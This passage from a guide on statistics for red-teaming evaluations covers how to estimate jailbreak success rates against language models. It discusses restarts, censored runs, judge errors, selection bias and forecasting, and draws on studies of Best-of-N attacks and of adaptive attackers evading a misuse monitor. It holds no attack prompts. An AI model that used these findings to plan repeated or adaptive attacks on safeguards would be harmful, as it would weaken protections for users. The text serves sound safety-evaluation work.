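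A safer way to include explanatory factors is to model the hazard one step at a time. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for agents that could end a 20-step episode by making a claim. Each step an agent took is one row of data, and a logistic regression estimates the log-odds of a claim at that step:

log[h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = α(t) + effects of the model and test condition

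The baseline α(t) can take any value at each step, so the hazard can rise or fall freely. But the regression assumes that a test condition shifts the log-odds by the same amount at every step. For an attack log, that would mean a safeguard is equally effective early and late in a search, and testers should check this assumption.

### Simulated restarts

When attempts depend on one another, a run of 1,000 attempts is a single observation of the search, and the run-level bootstrap already treats it as one. Evaluators can also use whole runs to estimate what would happen if an attacker abandoned each failed run at the cap and started again.

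Researchers in black-box optimization have a standard method for this. Their algorithms look for the lowest value of a function that they can only query, much as an attacker can only query a target. They measure an algorithm's runtime by the number of queries it makes before it first reaches a chosen value, which corresponds to the stopping time, T. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, describe how a widely used benchmarking platform handles runs that never get there. Applied to an attack on one request, the procedure is:

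1. Draw one of the request's runs at random.
2. If the run failed, add all its attempts to a running total, put it back and draw again.
3. If the run succeeded, add its attempts up to the success and stop. The total is one simulated running time.
4. Repeat the procedure hundreds or thousands of times to see how the totals vary.

Suppose a tester makes four runs on one request with a cap of 100 attempts. Two succeed, at attempts 20 and 60, and two fail. Each random draw from these runs has a 25% chance of picking each success and a 50% chance of picking a failure, which adds 100 attempts to the total. The possible totals up to the first success are therefore 20, 60, 120, 160, 220, 260 and so on.

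| Total attempts allowed | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 20 | 25% |
| 60 | 50% |
| 120 | 62.5% |
| 160 | 75% |
| 200 | 75% |
| 220 | 81.25% |
| 260 | 87.5% |

The expected total does not require simulation. If a run succeeds with probability s, the attacker will have (1 − s)/s failures on average before the first success, so

expected cost = average length of a successful run + [(1 − s)/s] × average length of a failed run

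In the example, this is 40 + 1 × 100 = 140 attempts. Dividing all the attempts in the log by the number of successes gives the same answer, (20 + 60 + 100 + 100)/2 = 140. This is the reciprocal of the pooled success rate from an earlier section.

The expected number of attempts is a poor guide to the attacker's chance of success within a given budget. *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms* (2013), a paper on randomized search algorithms, warns that comparing average running times alone can lead to wrong conclusions. For instance, an attack that always succeeds on attempt 140 has the same expected number of attempts as the one in the example, but its success rate is 0% rather than 50% with a budget of 100 attempts, and 100% rather than 62.5% with a budget of 140.

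The method assumes that restarts are independent, meaning that each run starts with no memory of earlier ones, makes fresh random choices and faces the same target. If a provider suspends accounts after repeated suspicious queries, a second run is less likely to succeed than the first, and simulated restarts overstate the attacker's chance of success. Simulated restarts may understate that chance if the attacker uses what it learned in earlier runs.

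Hansen and colleagues usually have about 15 runs per function, each on a slightly different version of it, and treat them as repetitions of the same problem. *COCO* (2016), a companion paper on the platform, states that simulated restarts make sense only if the versions can be read as random repetitions. Requests in a safety test can rarely be read that way. If a tester drew from all five runs in the first section's data, a failure on request E could be followed by a quick success on request A, and the simulation would wrongly count E as broken. Restarts should therefore draw only from runs on the same request. If none of those runs succeeded, the simulation would never end. Hansen and colleagues then leave the running time undefined but still count the problem in the denominator when they plot the share solved.

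Simulated restarts can also mislead when the limit on attempts exists only for the test. Hansen and colleagues warn that if such a limit ends more than half the runs, simulated restarts are likely to be too pessimistic about performance at or beyond it. In the example, a failed run might have succeeded at attempt 110 if the tester had let it continue, but the simulation sends it back to the start. For a search that gets stuck, the estimate could instead be too optimistic, because a fresh start may help more than another 100 attempts in the same run.

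The results can also be very noisy. Hansen and colleagues note that four successes in 15 runs do not differ significantly from none in 15 at the 5% level. With two successes in four runs, the exact 95% interval for the chance that a run succeeds is 7% to 93%.

### When to restart

An attacker does not have to wait for the cap before starting again. Eliazar and Reuveni (2020), in *Mean-performance of sharp restart I*, give a formula for the average cost of restarting at any fixed cut-off. For a cut-off of c attempts, it becomes

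expected cost = [P(T > 0) + P(T > 1) + … + P(T > c − 1)] / P(T ≤ c)

The numerator is the average number of attempts in a run that stops at its first success or after c attempts, whichever comes first. From a log of whole runs, we can estimate the ratio for every cut-off up to the cap. In the four-run example, the search takes an estimated 140 attempts per success with a cut-off of 100, 100 with a cut-off of 60, and 80 with a cut-off of 20.

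Whether restarting helps depends on the hazard. As *Tail-behavior roadmap for sharp restart* (2020) describes, each restart repeats the first stretch of the original hazard. If the stuck search in the earlier table restarted after every attempt, its hazard would stay at 40% and it would succeed within five attempts 92% of the time, instead of 60%. If the learning search did the same, its success rate would drop from 71% to 23%. With a constant hazard, restarting makes no difference at any cut-off. Eliazar and Reuveni show that, in continuous time, this is true only when completion times are exponential, which is the constant-hazard case.

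As a rough test, restarts help whenever the median running time is less than half the mean (Lorenz, 2017, *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts*). A run that stops at the median uses at most that many attempts and succeeds at least half the time, so the expected total is at most twice the median, which is less than the mean. Eliazar and Reuveni offer another test, under which restarting at some cut-off helps if the standard deviation exceeds the mean.

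Both tests require runs on a single request. In the mixture of easy and hard requests above, attempts on each request are independent and succeed at a constant rate, so restarting would not help. But across the mixture, the median stopping time without a cap is 8 attempts and the mean is 501, so restarting would appear to help under Lorenz's test. This is because applying the test to the mixture counts a restart as a chance to switch to an easier request.

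Choosing the cut-off from the same few runs used to estimate the expected number of attempts also makes an attack seem to need fewer attempts than it does. In the four-run example, the estimate of 80 attempts depends on one run that happened to succeed at attempt 20. The tester should choose a cut-off from one set of runs and estimate the expected number of attempts from another. Lorenz describes a strategy that avoids choosing a cut-off by mixing short runs with gradually longer ones. Whatever the distribution of running times, its expected number of attempts is within a logarithmic factor of that for the best fixed cut-off.

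### Ten adaptive turns and ten fresh starts

If an attacker restarts after every attempt, the search becomes a series of independent repeats of its first attempt. An adaptive attack should outperform these repeats to justify its complexity. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison while testing ways to detect misuse of Google's Gemini models. The attacker was a language model with up to ten turns per run. After each turn, it received feedback on whether the attempt had passed the monitor and whether the target had given a harmful answer. The attacker made 20 runs on each of 100 harmful requests.

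For the independent side, they took the number of runs that succeeded on the first turn, M out of 20, and estimated the chance of success in T independent tries as

1 − (1 − M/20)^T

Averaged over the requests, independent repeats had a higher success rate than the adaptive runs for every number of turns from two to ten. An automated search for better instructions to the attacker then raised the attacker's first-turn success rate from 20% to 26%, but independent repeats still succeeded more often.

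If anything, the formula understates the success rate of independent repeats, because this kind of estimate is too low on average, as the section on resampling noted. If the first turn succeeds 5% of the time, the true chance of at least one success in ten independent tries is 40%, but with 20 runs the formula gives 34% on average. For a request with one success in its 20 first turns, the unbiased estimator of Chen and colleagues gives 50%, compared with 40% for the formula. Using that estimator would widen the lead of independent repeats.

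The correction matters more for another variant, in which the attacker also saw a few random successes and failures from other runs. This variant beat the independent estimate by a margin that Kramár and colleagues call negligible, and the bias in the formula could be larger than that. The variant also used attempts from other runs, so its true budget was more than one attempt per turn.

The result comes from one attack system with at most ten turns, so it does not show that adaptive search is useless. A search that learns only after 50 failures would look equally bad within ten turns. Kramár and colleagues say the result does not contradict earlier work on a well-known adaptive attack, because that work did not include this comparison.

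Other testers could make the comparison from their existing logs if they have several runs per request. With only one run per request, the first-turn rate for each request is either 0% or 100%, so the formula gives the same average for any number of turns.

### Choosing the best of several attacks

Testers learn from earlier attempts too. They adjust an attack, compare versions and report the one with the highest score. If they use the same requests to choose the attack and to score it, the reported rate will be too high on average.

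Suppose ten attacks all have a true success rate of 50%, and a tester tries each on 100 requests. Each observed score has a standard error of five percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will average about 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, or near 58%. The table shows how the expected best score depends on the number of attacks and requests.

| Attacks tried | Best score on 100 requests | Best score on 1,000 requests |
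|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 53% | 51% |
| 10 | 58% | 52% |
| 100 | 63% | 54% |

An ordinary confidence interval for the best-scoring attack doesn't account for choosing that attack by its score. If ten attacks each have a true success rate of 50% and are each tested on 100 requests, a nominal 95% interval around the best score would contain 50% only about 78% of the time.

Attacks scored on the same requests usually have correlated errors, because an unusually easy set of requests raises all the scores together. If every pair of scores has correlation r, the excess in the expected best score is multiplied by √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.5 would lower that score from 58% to about 55%. Nearly identical versions of an attack cause little bias because their scores are highly correlated. Kramár and colleagues make a related argument when they choose settings for a combined detector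 directly on their test data, which they consider acceptable because they varied only one parameter.

The most reliable remedy is to choose the attack on one set of requests and score it once on another. The chosen attack's luck on the first set does not carry over to the second, so its expected score in the example is 50%. Scoring on fewer requests makes the estimate less precise. If a tester splits 159 requests in half, the standard error at a 50% success rate rises from 4.0 to 5.6 percentage points. If the tester keeps adjusting the attack after seeing its score on the second set, that set becomes tuning data too.

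Kramár and colleagues used separate validation data to choose among 100 versions of each detector, which differed only in their random starting values. For one design, the version that did best on the validation data had an error score of 0.025 on the test data. The lowest test score among the 100 versions was 0.019, so choosing on the test data would have made the error look about a quarter smaller. Some of that difference may be real, because the validation and test data came from different sources and choosing on the validation data may have missed a better version.

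A red team should hold out whole requests, including any rewordings of them, because an attack tuned to one wording may also work unusually well on another. Li and colleagues held out 20% of their conversations and used them only once, for the final evaluation. But they put the same questions to all nine models and split the data by conversation, so a question could appear in both parts with different models.

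If there are too few requests to set some aside, the tester can repeat the selection inside each bootstrap draw. For each draw, the tester resamples the requests, recomputes the scores of all ten attacks, picks the winner again and scores it on the requests left out of the draw, about 37% of the total. The average of these scores over many draws excludes the luck that helped each winner get selected, and the draws also show how often each attack wins. Scoring each winner on the same requests used to select it would make the problem worse. In the example, those scores would average about 61%, because the observed results already contain some luck and each redraw adds more.

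Kramár and colleagues used a related method to compare detector designs. They redrew the 100 trained versions of each design and selected the best by validation score each time. One leading design beat another in 51% of draws, so they had no evidence that either was better. They also found that an ordinary bootstrap gives poor error bars for the selected version. The best of the 100 versions appears in about 63% of redraws and is selected whenever it appears, so most redraws return the same value. They smoothed this out by adding slight random variation to the redrawn scores. Redrawing versions shows how the result depends on the particular versions trained. To see how it depends on the test set, one would redraw the requests instead.

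Picking the best attack separately for each request is a more extreme form of selection. The optimization platform has a similar composite, which uses the fastest algorithm from a 2009 workshop for each problem. This composite is two to three times as fast as the best individual algorithms, and Hansen and colleagues call it "artificial". In a safety test, counting a request as broken if any of ten attacks succeeded validly measures all ten used together, but the budget is then the total number of attempts across all ten.

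All the bootstrap methods require a selection rule that a program can repeat. If a person improved an attack by reading transcripts and trying out ideas, a program cannot reproduce the changes that person would have made after seeing different results, so the tester needs held-out requests.

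## Runs that end because of a budget limit or a wrong verdict

A run can end without a real success because the tester reaches a limit on attempts, time or money, or because the judge marks a failed attempt as a success. In both cases, the log records how long the run lasted but not when it would have succeeded. Estimates of the attack success rate can differ by 40 percentage points or more depending on how the tester counts these runs.

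### Runs with different caps

If every run has the same cap on attempts, the observed success curve needs no correction. When caps differ, some runs reach their cap without success before attempt k. The observed share of runs that succeeded within k attempts then counts these runs as failures, together with the runs that failed all k attempts.

The usual remedy comes from medical statistics, where patients often leave a study before the event of interest. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, named after a 1958 paper by Kaplan and Meier, uses the hazard at each attempt. If r(t) runs made attempt t and d(t) of them succeeded on it, the estimated chance of surviving that attempt is 1 − d(t)/r(t). Multiplying these chances gives

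estimated ASR@k = 1 − [1 − d(1)/r(1)] × … × [1 − d(k)/r(k)]

Suppose a tester makes four runs. The first succeeds at attempt 10, the second runs out of budget after attempt 20, the third succeeds at attempt 30, and the fourth makes 50 attempts without a success. All four runs made attempt 10, and three quarters of them failed at it. Only two runs made attempt 30, and half of them failed at it. The estimated chance of no success by attempt 30 is therefore 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, so the estimated success rate by that attempt is 62.5%.

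Counting the second run as a failure gives two successes in four runs, or 50%. This is too low on average, because the run could have succeeded between attempts 21 and 30. Dropping the run gives two in three, or 67%. This is too high on average, because runs that succeed early are less likely to be cut off, so dropping the cut-off runs removes mostly slow ones.

The reference article *Kaplan–Meier Estimator* also describes Efron's method, which gives the same answer. Each run starts with a weight of 1/4. When the second run ends at attempt 20, the method splits its weight equally between the two runs still going, which then have 3/8 each. The successes at attempts 10 and 30 have a combined weight of 1/4 + 3/8, or 62.5%.

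Caps can also differ when a tester merges two tests. Suppose the first test made up to 100 attempts on each of 100 requests and succeeded on 60. The second test drew 100 other requests from the same collection and made up to 1,000 attempts on each. It had succeeded on 60 by attempt 100 and on 80 by the end. Across both tests, 40% of the 200 runs had not succeeded by attempt 100. Only the 40 such runs in the second test continued, and half of them later succeeded, so the estimate of ASR@1,000 is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%. Counting the first test's unsuccessful runs as failures would give 70%, and dropping them would give 87.5%.

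### When the reason for stopping matters

The estimator requires cut-offs to be unrelated to difficulty. In the reference article's terms, knowing which runs ended early must not change the risk of the event for those that remain. A server outage probably meets this condition, as does a budget that runs out partway through a randomly ordered list of requests.

Abandoning requests that look hopeless breaks the condition. Suppose 50 of 100 requests have a per-attempt success rate of 5% and the other 50 can never succeed. After ten attempts, the tester correctly recognizes the impossible requests and drops them. About 20 of the vulnerable requests have succeeded by then, so only the other 30 or so continue. Nearly all of these succeed by attempt 100, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate reaches 99%, although the true figure is 50%.

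Less deliberate rules can have the same effect. A limit on total response length ends runs sooner when the target writes long answers, and a target that writes long answers may be closer to complying than one that refuses in a sentence. If the tester sets higher caps for some categories of harm, the cap is related to difficulty across the whole set but perhaps not within a category. Estimating a curve for each category and averaging the curves would solve that problem.

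A tester cannot tell from the log alone whether the condition holds, because the attempts needed to check it were never made. But counting every cut-off run as a failure gives the lowest possible success rate, and counting every one as a success gives the highest. For the four runs, the success rate by attempt 30 must lie between 50% and 75%. A tester who wants to save money on apparently hopeless requests can continue a random fifth of them to the cap and give each of those runs a weight of five.

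The Kaplan–Meier estimate describes what would have happened without account suspensions. If real attackers would face suspensions too, the tester should count a suspended run as a failure.

### Error bars for censored runs

Greenwood's formula, from 1926, gives the variance of the Kaplan–Meier estimate. With S for the estimated chance of surviving k attempts, it is

S² × Σ d(t) / {r(t) × [r(t) − d(t)]}

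where the sum runs over attempts up to k. If no run ended early, this reduces to the binomial variance S(1 − S)/n.

For the four runs at attempt 30, the sum is 1/12 + 1/2, and the standard error is 29 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors would give an interval from 6% to 119%. The reference article recommends calculating the interval for log(−log S) and converting back, which keeps it between 0% and 100%. This gives 19% to 99%, which is wide because there are only four runs.

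The formula also shows how much the first test's short runs reduce the standard error. At attempt 100, the standard error is 3.5 points for the merged tests and 4.9 for the second test alone. At attempt 1,000, it is 3.6 and 4.0. The reduction is much smaller there because the first test's runs provide no data on attempts 101 to 1,000.

Efron extended the bootstrap to censored data in *Censored Data and the Bootstrap* (1981). The method, as Akritas describes it in *Bootstrapping the Kaplan—Meier estimator*, resamples pairs that record when each observation ended and whether it ended in the event. For an attack log, this is the run-level bootstrap from the earlier section with one extra column. Dobler proved in *Bootstrapping the Kaplan-Meier Estimator on the Whole Line* (2016) that the method works in large samples over the full range of the curve, so it can also supply confidence bands for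 the whole curve.

Both methods can fail when the sample is small. In about 6% of resamples of the four runs, the estimate at attempt 30 is undefined because no run lasts beyond attempt 20 and at least one ends there without a success. Both methods also give an error of zero when the log has no successes. The exact binomial interval for the runs that reached attempt k is a cautious substitute.

### Survival analysis of attacks on language models

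Two recent papers apply these methods to language models. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 44 harmful scenarios with four wordings each. The attacker tried up to ten plans per prompt, of at most ten turns each, and stopped at the first plan that succeeded. The paper measured time by the number of plans.

Since every run had the same cap, the Kaplan–Meier curves are simply the observed success curves. Their intervals treat the prompts as independent, but the four wordings of each scenario are probably similar in difficulty. If the curves use all 176 prompts, the correct intervals could be up to twice as wide. The bootstrap intervals also appear to assume independence. On GPT-5.1, the success rate for prompts without hints about tools was 49.8%, plus or minus 10.2 points. That margin is close to the roughly 10.4 points expected from 88 independent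 prompts, but these prompts were two wordings each of 44 scenarios. If the two wordings always had the same outcome, the margin would be 14.8 points.

The more distinctive part of their analysis compares languages with a Cox model, which multiplies the hazard by a fixed factor for each language:

hazard in language x = baseline hazard for this scenario × exp(βₓ)

The factor exp(βₓ) is the hazard ratio relative to English. Each scenario has its own baseline, which can take any shape, so the comparison is between languages on the same scenario. A scenario on which the attack never succeeds in any language adds nothing to the estimate.

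On the Qwen3-Next model, the 95% interval for Telugu was 0.44 to 0.74, so attacks in Telugu were less likely to succeed at each step than attacks in English. With a ratio of 0.57, near the middle of that interval, a scenario with an 80% chance of success in English would have roughly a 60% chance in Telugu. On Gemini 3 Flash, the interval for Urdu was 1.18 to 2.08. Five of the 18 intervals excluded 1, compared with about one expected by chance if language made no difference. Two of the five only just excluded 1, with their nearest bounds at 0.98 and 1.04, and would include it after a correction for 18 comparisons.

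A single ratio is a fair summary only if it stays constant throughout the search. Li and colleagues tested this assumption on their conversations, censored at eight rounds, and found that it failed for their main measures of how the prompts changed. Their Cox models ranked conversations by risk well but predicted probabilities poorly, with an average squared error of 0.34, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. Models in which each factor stretches or shrinks the time to failure had an error of about 0.18. The comparison overstates these models' advantage, however, because their inputs included the whole-conversation summaries discussed in the previous section.

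### What a success costs

Reports often give the average number of attempts among successful runs. In the five-run data, that average is 115.5, but across all five runs there were 365.5 attempts per success. The difference of 250 is the failed run's 1,000 attempts divided by the four successes.

The average number of attempts over successful runs can also fall when a safeguard improves. If a new safeguard makes request D, which previously took 400 attempts, impossible to break and changes nothing else, D drops out of the average.

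| Measure (cap of 1,000) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with a success | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Mean attempts, successful runs only | 115.5 | 20.7 |
| Attempts per success | 365.5 | 687.3 |
| Mean attempts per run, up to the cap | 292.4 | 412.4 |
| Median attempts, all runs | 50 | 50 |

The safeguard weakened the attack but reduced the average number of attempts among successful runs to 20.7, less than a fifth of its earlier value. A lower cap has a similar effect on this average. If the tester had stopped every run at 100 attempts, it would also have been 20.7.

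Zhang and colleagues report the median number of queries to the first success, calculated only over requests that the attack broke at least once in 100 attempts. With no defense, the median was 1.5 to 1.8 for one attack and 11.2 to 25.2 for another. On one target, the second attack broke only 62% of requests, so its median excluded the hardest 38%. The median over all requests would be close to the 50th-fastest of the 62 successes, well above the median of those successes alone. The first attack still needs fewer queries, but the reported medians understate the gap on that target.

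Medians and ranks can include unsuccessful runs without inventing a stopping time. If all runs have the same cap, the tester only needs to rank the unsuccessful ones after all the successes. Hughes and colleagues did this when they compared the difficulty of requests across models, tying the unbroken requests for last place. The rank correlations were typically 0.6 to 0.8. If fewer than half the runs succeed, the median is "more than N".

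A mean over all runs would require knowing how long the unsuccessful ones would have taken, but the mean up to a fixed limit can be calculated without this. It is the area under the survival curve up to that limit, and with a shared cap it equals the average number of attempts per run. The reference article uses this limited mean for a study of liver disease that followed no patient beyond 13 years. It gives no overall mean survival time, but it estimates that patients lived an average of 3.29 years out of the first five.

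Talokar and colleagues instead use the area under the success curve, which they call Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery. An attack that succeeds on 80% of requests with the first of ten plans scores 8, while one that succeeds on 80% only with the tenth plan scores 0.8. The measure separates attacks with equal final success rates, but it can give the same score to attacks with different ones. An attack that succeeds on 40% of requests with the first plan and on no more after that scores 4, as does one that succeeds on 80% only with the sixth plan.

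A fair summary of cost therefore gives the success rate, the cap, the attempts per success and the median over all runs.

### Judges that stop a run too early

The longer a search runs, the more chances the judge has to end it with a false positive. If the judge wrongly passes a share f of failed attempts, and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly ends a run in which all N attempts would fail is 1 − (1 − f)^N.

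| Failed attempts wrongly passed | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3.9% | 33% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The last row uses a measured rate. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judges with human labels and found that one leading judge counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes on one data set and 3.9% on another. The rate would probably be lower in a long search, since most failed attempts are easily recognized refusals. Even so, keeping false stops below 5% of 1,000-attempt runs requires an error rate of about 1 in 19,500 failed attempts, which is far too low to measure on a few hundred labeled responses.

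A judge's precision, the share of its passes that are correct, depends on how common real successes are. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a judge that misses no successes and wrongly passes one failure in 1,000 will be wrong about half the time when it stops a run. Talokar and colleagues found a precision of 0.99 in 260 human-checked verdicts from the judge that decides whether a step of the attack succeeded, but that figure may not hold where successes are rarer.

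Missed successes distort measured ASR less, because the search continues and may succeed again. If the per-attempt rate is 1% and the judge misses a fifth of successes, measured ASR@100 falls from 63% to 55%, but ASR@500 falls only from 99% to 98%.

Human review can remove the false positives, but the tester must then decide how to count runs that ended on a rejected verdict. Such a run had failed up to that point but might have succeeded later, so it counts as cut off at the rejected attempt rather than as a failure through to the cap. The next table shows what happens over many runs when every request has a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, the judge wrongly passes 0.1% of failures, and reviewers correct every mistake. The true ASR@1,000 is 63%.

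| Treatment of false positives | Estimated ASR@1,000 |
|---|---|
| No review | 86% |
| Count as failures through to the cap | 43% |
| Drop the runs | 76% |
| Treat as cut off at the rejected verdict | 63% |

The last row relies on the Kaplan–Meier condition, which may not hold here because a request that draws a nearly harmful answer may be more likely than others to yield a real success soon after. It is safer to have someone review each success while the target is still available and resume the search if the verdict was wrong.

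A tester who later adopts a stricter definition of success faces the same problem. Zhang and colleagues found that one attack succeeded on 67 of 100 requests, but on only 24 if the answer had to contain operationally useful details. They could get the second count because they had judged all 100 attempts on every request. If each run had stopped at its first success of any kind, and that success was a vague answer, nobody would know whether a later attempt would have included those details.

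### The plateau in the Best-of-N results

Hughes and colleagues used three filters to reduce false positives. Their judge, GPT-4o with a standard grading prompt, often counted answers that only restated the request as successes, so they excluded responses that differed from the request by eight words or fewer. They also required responses to be longer than 50 words, which removed most answers that were too thin to be harmful and most of those in an unexpected language. The third filter excluded responses with phrases typical of a model trying to decipher the altered text instead of answering it.

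These filters acted during the search, so the run could continue. Afterwards, the researchers read every output the judge had flagged and reclassified the remaining false positives as failures. They counted an answer as harmful if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete.

In the published curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, the success rate levels off at large numbers of attempts. Hughes and colleagues attribute this plateau to the reclassified verdicts and say it incorrectly suggests a limit on performance. A run that stopped on a false positive at attempt 3,000 made no further attempts, yet it counts as a failure at 10,000. More runs end this way as the search goes on, and the curve cannot rise above the share of requests without a rejected verdict.

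Unlike the Best-of-N bootstrap, reclassification can bias the rate at the cap downward. The reported 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 124 of 159 requests, leaving 35 without a confirmed success. If ten of those runs had ended on a rejected verdict, the rate after a full search could have been anywhere from 78% to 84%. Hughes and colleagues suggest improving the classifier and resuming the search where it stopped. Publishing the attempt number of each rejected verdict would also let others calculate the Kaplan–Meier estimate.

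### One hundred chances for the judge to err

When Nguyen and colleagues drew 100 responses to each request in the experiment from the first section, they also judged success with a trained classifier and by informal manual review.

| How they judged success | Requests with a success |
|---|---|
| No stock refusal phrase | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Language model with written criteria | 50% |
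| Informal manual review | about 42% |

The refusal-phrase test does not check whether a response makes sense, and some responses were incoherent text containing words from the request. The manual figure is not a firm standard either, because it rests on one author's subjective judgment. That author's verdicts agreed closely with the model judge's on the cases the judge had passed.

The gap between 50% and 42% is only about four requests. If the manual review was right and the model judge scored all 100 responses to each request, independent errors on about 0.15% of failed responses would explain the gap. A judge that accurate would probably look excellent in an ordinary validation study.

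Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because they depend on the style of the response. In the main benchmark, an attack that translated requests into less common languages had a success rate of 96.0% by the refusal-phrase test and 2.7% by the model judge. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from one target and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. They also warn that a search guided by a judge may find responses that score well but give no useful help. An error rate measured on ordinary responses would not reveal this, so they recommend validating the whole procedure, including the choice among many responses, and using a separate judge for the final evaluation where possible.

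### How often a found attack works again

Even a correct verdict shows only that an attack worked once. Hughes and colleagues sent each successful prompt another 100 times to get the repeat rate of about 20% mentioned in the first section. The repeat rate at a temperature of 1 averaged 30% for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. Among the text models, the rate ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

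This drop from one success in one try to a much lower rate is a result of selection. Let R be the chance that a particular prompt works each time someone sends it. A search that sends fresh prompts until one works finds prompts in proportion to R, so the average repeat rate of the prompts it finds is

E[R²] / E[R] = E[R] + Var(R) / E[R]

The repeat rate would equal the per-attempt rate if all prompts were equally good, and it would be 100% if each prompt either always or never worked. The measured rates fall between these two values, so randomness in the target's responses and differences between prompts both seem to matter.

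Suppose one prompt in 50 works 40% of the time and the rest work 0.2% of the time. About 1% of attempts succeed, and the prompts that succeed work again 32% of the time on average. About a fifth of these successful prompts come from the 0.2% group and will almost never work again.

Changing the temperature to 0 made the results more extreme, with most prompts working either nearly every time or almost never, as one would expect when the target's answer barely varies. The average success rate rose only slightly, from about 29% to 33% across the six text models (a caption in the paper gives 32% and 47%, which do not match the figures for the individual models). The prompts came from searches at temperature 1, so some had succeeded through an unusual response that the model would not give at temperature 0.

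A 20% repeat rate should not reassure a defender much, because an attacker can resend a prompt. If every found prompt worked 20% of the time, an attacker who sent one ten times would have an 89% chance of at least one success. If one prompt in five always worked and the others never did, the chance would still be 20%. Because the average is the same in both cases, testers should also report the distribution of repeat rates across prompts, and exclude the original success from both figures.

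### Requiring the same verdict several times

Monteuuis and colleagues propose a stricter measure, Consistency for Attack Success, which counts a success only if all k verdicts are "harmful". If each verdict is "harmful" with probability v, independently of the others, the probability of a counted success is v^k. Unlike ASR@k, this measure cannot rise as k increases.

In their tests, requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points, from 96% to 80% for one attack. The fall disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0, so the ten verdicts seem to concern the same response, and the fall measures how inconsistent the judge is, not how unreliable the attack is. They interpret it instead as evidence that ordinary success rates are inflated. With ten verdicts required, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 cut one attack's measured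 rate from 86% to 32%. The paper's introduction describes this 54-point drop as an increase in the single-verdict rate, which its detailed results contradict.

Requiring unanimity also rejects real successes. A judge that recognizes a harmful response 95% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time. A majority vote would nearly always accept that response and nearly always reject one that the judge flags as harmful 5% of the time. Neither rule corrects a mistake that the judge makes consistently. At temperature 0, a judge that wrongly passes a response will pass it every time.

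Monteuuis and colleagues also apply their rule during the search, where a prompt must produce a harmful verdict several times in a row, with a new response from the target each time, before the run can stop as a success. Raising the requirement from one verdict to ten increased the share of prompts that later passed ten verdicts by 12 to 30 percentage points. This version does test whether an attack is repeatable, but it is very demanding, since a prompt with a 20% repeat rate would pass ten times in a row about once in ten million tries.

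A tester who only wants to prevent false stops can use a second, different judge to check each apparent success before the run ends. If each judge wrongly passes 0.1% of failures and their errors are independent, the chance of a false stop in 1,000 attempts falls from 63% to 0.1%. The protection would be much weaker if the two judges made the same mistakes.

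## Predicting success beyond the largest budget tried

A tester who capped runs at 1,000 attempts may want to know how often an attacker with 10,000 attempts would succeed. Resampling the log cannot estimate this, because a request that was unbroken after 1,000 attempts has no success in its record and so stays unbroken in every redraw. In the five-run data, the curve stays at 80% however far we extend it. If the tester had continued those runs to 10,000 attempts, the result would have been 80% or 100%, depending on whether request E was broken. Predicting which, or giving odds, requires an assumption about how hard the unbroken requests are to break.

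### Power-law forecasts

Hughes and colleagues assumed that the success curve follows a power law:

−log(ASR@k) = a × k^(−b)

Under the power law −log(ASR) = a·k^(−b), where ASR is the attack success rate after k attempts, plotting log(−log(ASR)) against log k gives a straight line. This line was fitted by linear regression and extended to larger budgets. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated b at 0.31 for text attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the whole run of up to 10,000 attempts, so each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves −log(ASR). Starting from the reported 41% at 100 attempts, the formula gives 65% at 1,000 and 81% at 10,000, compared with reported rates of 63% and 78%.

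Hughes and colleagues tested the forecast by fitting the line to only the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the success rate at 10,000 for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The average error across models and types of input was 4.6 percentage points (4.4 for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio). The forecasts were accurate for some of the more robust systems but consistently too low where the final success rate was high.

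They attribute the shortfall to the unbroken requests, which their resampling treats as impossible to break. The upward bias from resampling stopped runs probably contributes too, because it raises the left side of the curve but not the value at the cap, which makes the fitted line too flat. Suppose the observed success rate is 42% at 100 attempts, 60% at 1,000 and 78% at 10,000. A power law through the first two points predicts 74% at 10,000. Resampling the first 1,000 attempts of each run raises the first point to 49% and leaves the second at 60%, which lowers the prediction to 69%.

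The error bars on these forecasts come from the same resampled trajectories, so they leave out most of the uncertainty (see the section on resampling).

### The modified bootstrap

To correct the low forecasts, Hughes and colleagues tried a second method, which gives unbroken requests a small chance of success:

1. Give each broken request a per-attempt rate of 1/T.
2. Find the smallest of these rates. Give each unbroken request a rate between that value and one 1.5 orders of magnitude (about 32 times) lower, drawn uniformly on a logarithmic scale.
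3. Simulate a new stopping time for every request from the geometric distribution, which describes independent attempts at a constant rate, up to the cap.
4. Calculate the success curve from the simulated stopping times, and repeat to get many trajectories.
5. Fit a power law to the trajectories and extend it as before.

In the five-run data, requests A to D get rates of 1 in 2, 1 in 10, 1 in 50 and 1 in 400. Request E gets a rate between 1 in 400 and about 1 in 12,600. The simulated curve starts at 12.5%, the average of 1/T, and reaches 87% at 1,000 attempts, compared with the observed 80%.

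The method reduced the text forecast error from 5.0 to 3.3 points for GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also improved the text forecasts for the two Gemini models, although it changed them from too low to too high. On images, its forecasts were about double the actual success rates of 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 25% for Gemini Pro, overestimating them by 32 and 26 points.

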